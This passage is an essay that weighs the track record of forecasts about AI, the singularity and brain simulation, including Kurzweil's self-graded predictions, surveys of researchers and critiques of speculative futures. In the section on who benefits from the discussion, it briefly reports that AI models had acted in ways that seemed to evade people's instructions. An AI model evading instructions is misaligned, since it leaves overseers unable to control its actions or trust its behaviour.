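Researchers have been giving dates for thinking machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Like Henry Adams's law and the population equation of 1960, most of the early forecasts failed. In 1958 the American economist Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

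| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | Computer is world chess champion by 1968 | Computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Not built |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Not by 1985 |
| Minsky | 1970 | Average human intelligence by 1973–78 | Not by 1978 |
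| Moravec | 1988 | Computing power of a brain for $10 million by 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | About 2003 and 2017, on his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Computer beats the chess champion by 1998 | 1997 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-sized robots that can do almost any simple chore by 2010 | Not by 2010 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Fastest supercomputer does 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009 | 2012 |
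| Kurzweil | 1999 | Lifelike three-dimensional phone calls are routine by 2019 | Not by 2019 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | Personal computers match a brain by about 2020, and $1,000 buys that power by about 2023 | Far short |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Computers disappear into clothing and send images to the retina by 2010 | Not by 2010 |

Good deserves more credit than Simon, because he gave a probability. A forecaster who says that something is slightly more likely than not should be wrong nearly half the time. Vinge's forecast could still come true, because more than three years remain in his range of dates, which he stood by in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

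Moravec's hardware forecast was too cautious. He thought a humanlike computer would need ten trillion calculations per second. Virginia Tech built a machine that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a $699 graphics card could match it. Neither machine could think like a person. Moravec correctly predicted that the computing power would arrive, but he could not work out from this when anyone would know how to use it.

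### How Kurzweil scores his own predictions

Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions for people to grade them in bulk. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he first counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 102 of them correct or nearly so. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 in the same book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total, a figure that the Russian news agency RIA Novosti was still repeating in March 2026.

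Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to check Ray Kurzweil's predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that nine people graded 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group did the same through a volunteering website. Armstrong later had 34 volunteers grade 105 predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives their results.

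| Who graded | Year predicted | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Website volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

(The remaining answers were "partly correct" in Kurzweil's counts and "cannot decide" in the others.)

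Kurzweil calls a prediction essentially correct if it comes true within a few years of its date. This generosity explains only a small part of the gap, because his score falls only from 86 to 78 per cent if the 12 late predictions are not counted as correct. In a film he made, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future was right. That is a fair reply to critics who said it would take centuries. But he took up forecasting because he believed that inventors usually fail through bad timing, and an inventor who launches a product four years early may go bankrupt.

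The wording of the predictions matters much more. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct partly because people carried music players in their pockets. He also marked as correct a prediction that computers would hold patients' lifetime records. A 2008 survey had found that only 38 per cent of American doctors used even a partial electronic system, but he argued that he had never said such records would be common. By this rule, almost any prediction counts as correct once one example exists. The volunteers seem to have asked whether his predictions described ordinary life in 2009, which is how the book presents them.

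The number of predictions also depends on who is counting. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though most local roads would still be conventional. The first half is false and the second is true, so the sentence scores 50 per cent if counted as two predictions and zero if counted as one.

None of these percentages accounts for how hard the predictions were to get right. Of the predictions for 2019, the volunteers gave the highest accuracy rating to the one that a human underclass would still be an issue. IEEE Spectrum makes a similar point about Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 forecast of a society connected by computer networks. France had been giving telephone customers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 people there were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and talk to strangers. A better test would compare Kurzweil's predictions with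 others made about the same things at the same time, but nobody has collected enough of those.

Armstrong still thought 30 per cent was far better than chance, since many of the predictions were specific and unusual. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) called Kurzweil's record surprisingly good and his own assessment of it very inaccurate. That seems fair for his predictions for 2009, but less so for those for 2019. The volunteers unanimously rejected five of the 2019 predictions, all about lifelike virtual communication or touch. Two others, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

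### The $1,000 brain

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts need no volunteers, because they are numbers. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the brain's capacity, by about 2023. In an interview with the American radio programme Science Friday, he gave the latest figure on his own graph as 135 billion calculations per second for each dollar. For $1,000 that makes

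135 billion × 1,000 = 1.35 × 10¹⁴

which is about 150 times too little. Closing the gap would take just over seven doublings, or nearly ten years at the sixteen-month pace that Kurzweil now reports. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* also finds a hundredfold shortfall and expects $1,000 to buy only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2045. That would mean a doubling every three and a half years at best, so it assumes that progress will slow sharply.

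A consumer graphics card gives a similar result. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, does about 105 trillion standard calculations per second. That is about 50 trillion per $1,000, almost 400 times short of the prediction. But AI programs can use much less precise arithmetic, and Nvidia's highest figure for the card, which counts those simpler operations, is about 3,400 trillion per second. On that count, $1,000 buys about a twelfth of a brain's computing power. This may be the fairer comparison, because Kurzweil assumed in 2001 that engineers would build special circuits for neural networks, at least a hundred times cheaper per calculation than ordinary chips.

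His forecast for supercomputers came closer. In 2001 he expected one to match the brain by 2010. The fastest machine in 2010 was nearly eight times too slow, but IBM's Sequoia reached the required speed, a peak of 20 quadrillion calculations per second, in 2012. Governments can make up for slow progress by buying a bigger machine, which isn't possible when the budget is fixed at $1,000.

The predicted dates also depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power that nobody can check. In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil said he had figured that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, one 20,000th of his 2001 estimate. If he meant this figure to cover the whole brain, an ordinary graphics card passed it in 2008.

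### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Kurzweil is unusual in leaving so many predictions to check. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala judged AI forecasters more generally, using 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

Researchers expected forecasts of human-level AI to be poor. Studies of expert judgement show that people develop skill when they do the same task many times and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI may wait thirty years to find out, and makes such predictions only a few times in a career.

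The data fitted this expectation. Experts often disagreed by fifty years, so most had to be far from the truth. The most common prediction, made by 21 of the 62 experts and 13 of the 33 non-experts, was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. One cynical theory is that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespans could be estimated chose a date within five years of their expected death.

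Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found a spreadsheet error in the comparison, and Armstrong accepted that the data did not show that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. The experts' predictions still disagreed with one another. The collection of predictions is also biased towards bold forecasts, because people who have no idea when AI will arrive seldom publish a date.

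People have often predicted that AI is about twenty years away. That is a good reason to distrust any one forecast, but it doesn't mean the next one will fail. People who made this prediction in 2012 were forecasting dates between 2028 and 2037, which many AI researchers now consider realistic.

### A human brain in ten years

The best-known failed forecast about brains came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, who founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that his team could build a human brain within ten years. The following year, Kurzweil cited the project's plan to simulate the whole human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, by 2018. His own guess for the full brain was about 2029.

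In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal for the Human Brain Project as one of two research programmes to receive around €1 billion each over ten years. In 2014 the project's leaders cut research on thinking and behaviour from its core, and more than 150 neuroscientists published a letter threatening a boycott. About 800 people eventually signed it. The signatories argued that the project was badly run and too narrowly focused on simulation. An independent mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015, and the project's board dissolved the three-man committee through which Markram had led the project.

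The new leaders gave up on the simulation of a whole human brain that Markram had promised and concentrated on building shared tools for neuroscience. When the Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, it had spent about €600 million. It left useful results, including a detailed atlas of the human brain, a computing service that researchers still use, and a method of modelling individual patients' brains that French hospitals have been testing to guide epilepsy surgery.

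Blue Brain continued with Swiss funding until the end of 2024. Its best-known publication, from 2015, described a model of about 31,000 rat neurons. A later, larger rat model had only one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. The non-profit Open Brain Institute took over the project's software.

Markram missed his date mainly for lack of data. Supercomputers became powerful enough to run as many simple neurons as a human brain has, but nobody had measured how the brain's neurons connect or behave. Markram was also asking for money, which gives a scientist a reason to choose a near date. His critics could see that he lacked the measurements to build a simulated brain, even without knowing when one would be possible.

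### Milestones that came early

Experts have also underestimated how quickly computers would improve. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who played the board game Go, told The New York Times that it might take another hundred years or more for a computer to beat the best Go players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed it would take ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

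Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of school competition problems. They expected the best program to solve about 13 per cent by June 2022 and to reach 50 per cent only in 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50 per cent in June 2022. Also in 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025.

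Progress was faster still in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard set-up it scored 70.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

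Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026, fourteen years after their paper. They were right that nobody could date it. A year before the proof, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave about a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which included the Riemann hypothesis.

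These successes help Kurzweil's case. He told Science Friday that when he chose 2029 for human-level AI, other experts' average guess was a hundred years. Machines have already become much better at the Turing test, on which he has a bet. In a 2025 study at the University of California, San Diego, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires interviews lasting hours, so this doesn't settle it, but 2029, the boldest date in his 1999 book, may turn out to be one of his most accurate predictions.

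### What AI researchers expect

Large surveys avoid one weakness of published predictions by also reaching researchers who would never volunteer a date. Grace and her colleagues have asked researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when there will be a 50 per cent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They have also asked when machines will be able to do every job.

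| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Jobs consist of tasks, so the dates in the last two columns should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. The researchers evidently had no settled forecast for the survey to record, and small changes in the wording produced very different answers.

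The forecast for tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT was released. Revising a forecast after a surprise is sensible, but a change that large shows that the group had been too sure of its earlier view. AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that the survey's dates are probably a poor guide to what the same people would answer today.

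Neuroscientists are much more cautious about their own field. The memory researchers surveyed gave a median date of 2125 for emulating a human brain, about eighty years after Kurzweil's predicted date for the singularity.

### Computing compared with bodies and brains

Forecasts about computers have a better record than forecasts about the human body. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. A panel whose verdicts Richard Albright published in 2002 judged that fewer than half were good and timely predictions, but that about 80 per cent of those about computers and communications were. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed research on long-range forecasting, thinks Kahn and Wiener's overall record may have been that poor, and found no sign that they had practised estimating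 probabilities.

Albright's explanation was that computing had steady trends in price and performance that forecasters could extend. Medicine has few such trends. In 2010 Kurzweil wrote that medicine's new methods would be a million times more powerful within twenty years. American life expectancy was a little under 79 in 2010 and about 79 in 2024. According to RIA Novosti, Kurzweil now says that people will solve ageing within five to ten years.

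The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, by about 2050. In December 2025 a program from the start-up Axiom solved all twelve of that year's Putnam problems, though it took longer than the permitted time on some of them. Robots could fold laundry by then too, but much more slowly than people. Moravec had noticed in the 1980s that reasoning is easier to automate than seeing and moving. Reasoning feels hard to people because it is a recent skill, while seeing and moving feel easy because evolution has refined them for hundreds of millions of years.

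Some forecasts about medical AI failed even when the software was good. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals are still short of radiologists, who also talk to doctors, plan treatment and take responsibility for mistakes.

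The division between computing and biology has exceptions. AlphaFold solved most of the problem of predicting protein shapes in 2020, earlier than many biologists expected. This was possible because laboratories had spent decades measuring about 170,000 shapes, which provided examples to train the program and answers to check it against. Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality concerned computers but failed badly, partly because they required comfortable devices that people wanted to wear.

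Forecasts therefore seem to do best when progress has a clear measure and a machine can easily make many attempts. Much of AI research meets those conditions, but copying a person's brain does not, because nobody has agreed on what would count as a good copy and every attempt requires a brain. So Kurzweil's successful predictions about computers are only weak evidence for his dates for nanobots and uploading.

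### What each side assumes about history

Forecasters can accept all of this evidence and still disagree because they hold different views of history. *Making AI Inevitable*, by Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University, divides writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect it to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt that it can or will. It traces the disagreement to three questions: whether a nonbiological thing can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long run.

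Each camp has a strong and a weak version. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist, because he regards the singularity as the continuation of a process that began with the Big Bang, and has called it humanity's destiny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds a weaker version. He thinks superhuman intelligence is likely if it is technically possible and current trends continue, but he admits that both conditions could fail.

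The record of forecasts counts more heavily against the claim that the singularity must come than against Bostrom's version. Someone who believes it must come can treat each missed date as a delay, so no ordinary failure would count against the belief. Bostrom's version can lose support if trends stop and gain it if they continue. Sceptics' claims that machines will never do some particular thing can be tested in a similar way, and in mathematics such claims have been proving wrong.

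Fisher and Severini think the dispute is mainly philosophical, and that knowing how today's AI works does little to settle it. Their view was more convincing when they wrote in January 2025. Since then, AI's results in mathematics have changed some people's forecasts, including Dwarkesh Patel's, without changing their philosophical views. But Fisher and Severini are right that no one can tell from technical knowledge alone whether the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty or the start of the Industrial Revolution.

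They also point out that people who believe transformative AI is coming have a reason to race to build it first, which makes it more likely to come. Something like this may have happened with computer chips. Randy Isaac, a research manager at IBM, called Moore's law a set of industry expectations and goals, and chip companies planned their spending around it for decades. Kurzweil thinks the trend has a deeper cause, since computing was speeding up long before anyone formulated the law. Belief in a forecast can attract money and talent, as it did for both Moore's law and the Human Brain Project. But engineers already knew how to make smaller transistors, while nobody knew how to measure a human brain.

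## When does a speculative future deserve serious attention?

Some critics would set the singularity and mind uploading aside before weighing any evidence for them. They object that belief in these futures is religious belief expressed in technical language, that its advocates treat mere possibilities as urgent problems, or that discussing them helps AI companies and distracts from harms AI already causes.

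### Religion in technical dress

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2010) finds the same story in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil as in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation.

| Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
| --- | --- |
| Good people suffer in a corrupt world | Minds suffer in bodies that learn slowly, forget and die |
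| God will soon create a perfect kingdom | Technology will soon create a world of superintelligent machines |
| The saved receive glorious new bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| The dead rise | Powerful computers simulate the dead |
| God has fixed the outcome in advance | Evolution makes the outcome inevitable |

Even the order of events can match that in Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it. In the optimists' version, robots create a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life altogether. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained in 2010 that books on the singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

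The philosopher Diane Proudfoot suggests that fear of death may motivate belief in the singularity and mind uploading. According to terror management theory in psychology, people who are reminded of death hold more strongly to beliefs that promise some form of survival. The theory is weaker than it once seemed, because 21 laboratories repeated one of its best-known experiments and did not find the effect. Proudfoot also accepts that a prediction is not false just because people find it comforting.

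The parallels do weaken the evidence from engineers' opinions. If many engineers expect the singularity because they grew up with stories like it, their agreement is weak evidence that it will happen. But researchers can check whether software efficiency doubles faster than research gets harder, or whether a scan can recover the strength of a synapse, without relying on those opinions.

Geraci thinks the Western belief comes from its Judaeo-Christian background, and he contrasts it with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas let people welcome robots without expecting an apocalypse. That explanation now fits uploading better than superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, named artificial superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. Wu could have picked up the idea from American companies, but he did not need a Christian upbringing to find it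 plausible. The religious parallel is also weaker for an intelligence explosion, which involves no promise of salvation and which Vinge thought might kill everyone.

Some religious people are comfortable with the comparison. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agrees that the singularity is not a religion but considers it compatible with religious views.

Another version of the charge concerns the evidence for the belief rather than its origin. In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues compared the singularity to a miracle, since both are momentous, distant in time and unseen by believers. They concluded that believers in the singularity had neither a proof nor enough observations, and so relied on faith whether or not it eventually happened. Vinge replied that hardly any forecast about science could meet this standard, and that people who have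 to plan compare several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming.

Bringsjord's group proposed watching for a machine that could write a program when given a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. AI models now do this in seconds. They have not triggered a runaway improvement in intelligence, but someone who expects more capable machines in 2026 is relying on much more than faith.

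### "If" and "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to arguments that begin with a possible technology and end with a problem that demands attention now. One of his examples concerns research on ageing. If doctors could stop people ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. Some advocates of the research conclude that anyone who opposes it today is letting people die. That follows only if the research is likely to succeed in time to save those people, which the advocates assume but have not shown.

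Writers on uploading do the same. The essay about grandchildren in 2110 blames their ancestors' deaths on bad philosophy, but bad philosophy could have caused those deaths only if someone had been able to upload the ancestors.

Nordmann also criticises a 2006 passage in which Bostrom wrote that assuming human-level AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was no more reasonable than assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that it was therefore important to consider that people might build it within fifty years. Nordmann answers that being unable to rule something out does not make it as likely as not. He is right about the logic, but Bostrom only asked people to consider the possibility, and that looks like good advice twenty years later.

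His other examples have aged unevenly. He mocked a workshop on devices that let paralysed people communicate through brain signals. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the workshop's minutes, they might approach natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. The technology did come, but later. In 2020 the best implants still allowed fewer than 20 words a minute, but in 2023 two American teams reported 62 and 78, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

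He also gave the privacy of thoughts as a typical "if and then" worry. In 2025 researchers at Stanford decoded sentences that volunteers with brain implants only imagined saying, and got up to 74 per cent of the words right. To protect private thoughts, they had the device start decoding only after the user imagined a password. Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information people extract from it.

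This supports Michelfelder's (2011) argument in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* that speculation lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Waiting is also risky. In 1980 the British writer David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to control when nobody yet knows what it will do, and that by the time its effects are clear, it is often too entrenched to change.

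Nordmann has a deeper objection to plans for improving human beings. He thinks people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are, so they imagine a machine with better parts, which remembers more or runs faster. This makes it hard to decide whether to upload, because Agar's wager depends on how good life as an upload would be, and nobody can estimate that for a mind millions of times more intelligent than their own. But an upload that began as a faithful copy, with an ordinary virtual body, would be much easier to imagine.

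Nordmann thinks philosophers can still use thought experiments, because an imaginary choice of body or mind can teach people about their values as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast. His rule for forecasts is that an imagined future deserves scrutiny if it is already used to justify funded research, because the funders have made it part of the present.

### Who benefits from the discussion

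Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that AI companies gain when people direct that concern toward remote futures. The leading companies warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic and suggest that governments should license only firms with strong safeguards, a description they apply to themselves. They also keep their own work secret, and they sell AI to oil companies while advertising it as a solution to climate change. Grba adds that the scholars who study threats to human survival are mostly white men at wealthy Western institutions, often funded by technology entrepreneurs.

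A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Grba's criticism does not show how large the danger is, but it is a good reason to get the evidence from people the companies do not pay, and to be suspicious of rules that also shut out competitors.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of remote dangers distracts people from present ones. Their survey experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity worried more about that, but no less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They still worried more about these immediate harms than about extinction. The experiments measured individuals' reactions to headlines, so they can't show whether such talk affects how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their money.

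Grba reports that Open Philanthropy gave about $413 million for research on AI risks between 2012 and 2024. Anthropic raised about two hundred times as much, $81 billion, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If spending on AI has crowded out help for the poor or the climate, research on AI risks accounts for very little of that spending.

Some concerns that once seemed remote have also become current. By late 2026, AI models had acted in ways that seemed to evade people's instructions, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Grba's paper treats machines that escape human control as a fantasy based on guesswork, but a safeguard against AI evading instructions helps with today's systems whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

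### The argument from high stakes

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers wrote that an intelligence explosion could end poverty and disease or end the human race, so even a small chance of one was worth thinking about, particularly if people could influence the outcome. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that nobody can avoid assumptions about the distant future. Governments already rely on them when they store nuclear waste or plan for climate change, and he thinks it is better to state the assumptions and criticise them.

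According to an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, if everything will be radically different after the singularity, past data cannot show whether to expect paradise or extinction, so nobody can assign a probability to either. Bostrom replies to doubts of this kind that predictability comes in degrees. It may be hard to predict where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five. Engineers can also study machines that do not yet exist, and some outcomes depend on decisions people make beforehand, such as what goals they give an AI.

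The usual way to combine high stakes with low odds is to multiply them. Suppose that a $100 million research programme would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people alive. If *p* is the probability of that disaster without the programme, the expected number of lives saved is

*p* × 1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000 = *p* × 800,000

For comparison, charities that hand out mosquito nets can save a life for roughly $5,000.

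| Probability of disaster (*p*) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80,000 | $1,250 |
| 1% | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | 800 | $125,000 |
| One in a million | 0.8 | $125 million |

The programme beats the nets if *p* is above 2.5 per cent. This threshold is the most useful result, because people who disagree about the exact probability can still ask whether it is above or below that figure. The table also shows how much the comparison depends on a guess. Grba criticises expected value in general for this, and points out that someone has to decide both what counts as valuable and how likely it is.

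Averaging different people's guesses doesn't solve the problem. If one adviser says 10 per cent and another says one in a million, the average is about 5 per cent, and the programme looks twice as good as the nets. If the sceptic changes her estimate to one in a billion, the average hardly moves, so the more alarmed adviser effectively decides the answer.

The sums become stranger if they include people who have not been born. If a billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived a hundred years, there would be 10¹⁶ of them in total. If those lives count, the programme would save an expected million people at $100 each even if the chance of disaster were one in a million. By this method, a large enough imagined catastrophe can outweigh any doubt about whether it will happen. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom himself has written about it.

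The programme might also do harm. Grba's example is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom discussed preventing technological catastrophes by making everyone wear cameras and microphones that AI would monitor. A government could adopt that system to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen, and use it against its critics.

High stakes are a good reason to pay for research into whether a danger is real, since the research costs little and can stop if the danger proves unreal. They are a much weaker reason to accept serious harm now based on a guess.

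### Laboratories that act on the prospect

People now do much more about the singularity than about uploading. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI reports that he wanted time to improve security and to make the model's behaviour match human intentions more closely, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. He said the delay would continue if safety had not improved enough by January.

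Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In October and November METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. This is the most direct evidence that AI speeds up its own development, though it does not show that this could continue without more computers. At the doubled pace, Anthropic loses about as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in three months a year earlier.

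Amodei also asked for laws that would require independent testing and stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability without better safeguards. He still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among ten equally likely options.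 This gives regulators a number, but it has the same weakness as other scales of intelligence. Training by trial and error can make a model much better at research without making it much better at predicting text.

Grba would have reason to be suspicious of both announcements. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious loss, although share prices move for many reasons. Both companies are also still building the machines they warn about.

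Other critics think the danger is real and the companies' response too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Someone who shares this distrust can still conclude that governments should prepare for superhuman AI, because untrustworthy companies would make it more dangerous.

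### Who acts on uploading

Uploading once received more official attention than most accounts of its history mention. Geraci describes conferences from 2001 onwards, sponsored by America's National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, where some participants openly hoped to move human minds into machines. One of the organisers, William Bainbridge, ran a programme at the foundation and later helped found a group that aimed to make uploading possible. Geraci also credits Kurzweil, who testified to Congress in 2003, and other advocates with helping to double Congress's spending on nanotechnology research. A congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report.

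That history is a reason for caution about Nordmann's rule. Kurzweil's vision deserved scrutiny because it helped win public money, but the money did not make his nanobots more likely to arrive. The same applies to AI laboratories. Their plans show what they believe and intend, but the abilities of their existing models are better evidence that they may succeed.

Funders already pay for some of the work that uploading would require, usually for other reasons. In 2023 America's National Institutes of Health announced grants of $150 million over five years for better ways to map the wiring of mammalian brains, to help understand the brain and its disorders. The budget of the wider BRAIN Initiative, which includes those grants, then fell by about half in two years. These projects would be worth funding even if uploading were impossible, so their supporters do not need to justify them by multiplying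 a tiny probability of uploading by an enormous benefit.

By Nordmann's rule, uploading deserves much less public attention than superhuman AI. Only a few companies and foundations pursue it directly. Governments could also correct a mistake about how to regulate uploads later, because researchers would probably emulate a mouse first, and that would give some warning.

Dying people cannot wait to find out whether mind uploading will work. Several hundred people have already had their bodies or heads frozen, and companies such as Nectome offer to preserve brains for a future that may never come. Patients considering preservation face practical questions, such as whether the method preserves what memory depends on, who will look after the brain for a century, and whether they may choose the time of death so that the preservation works. Doctors and regulators can address these questions now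 without deciding whether uploading will ever work.
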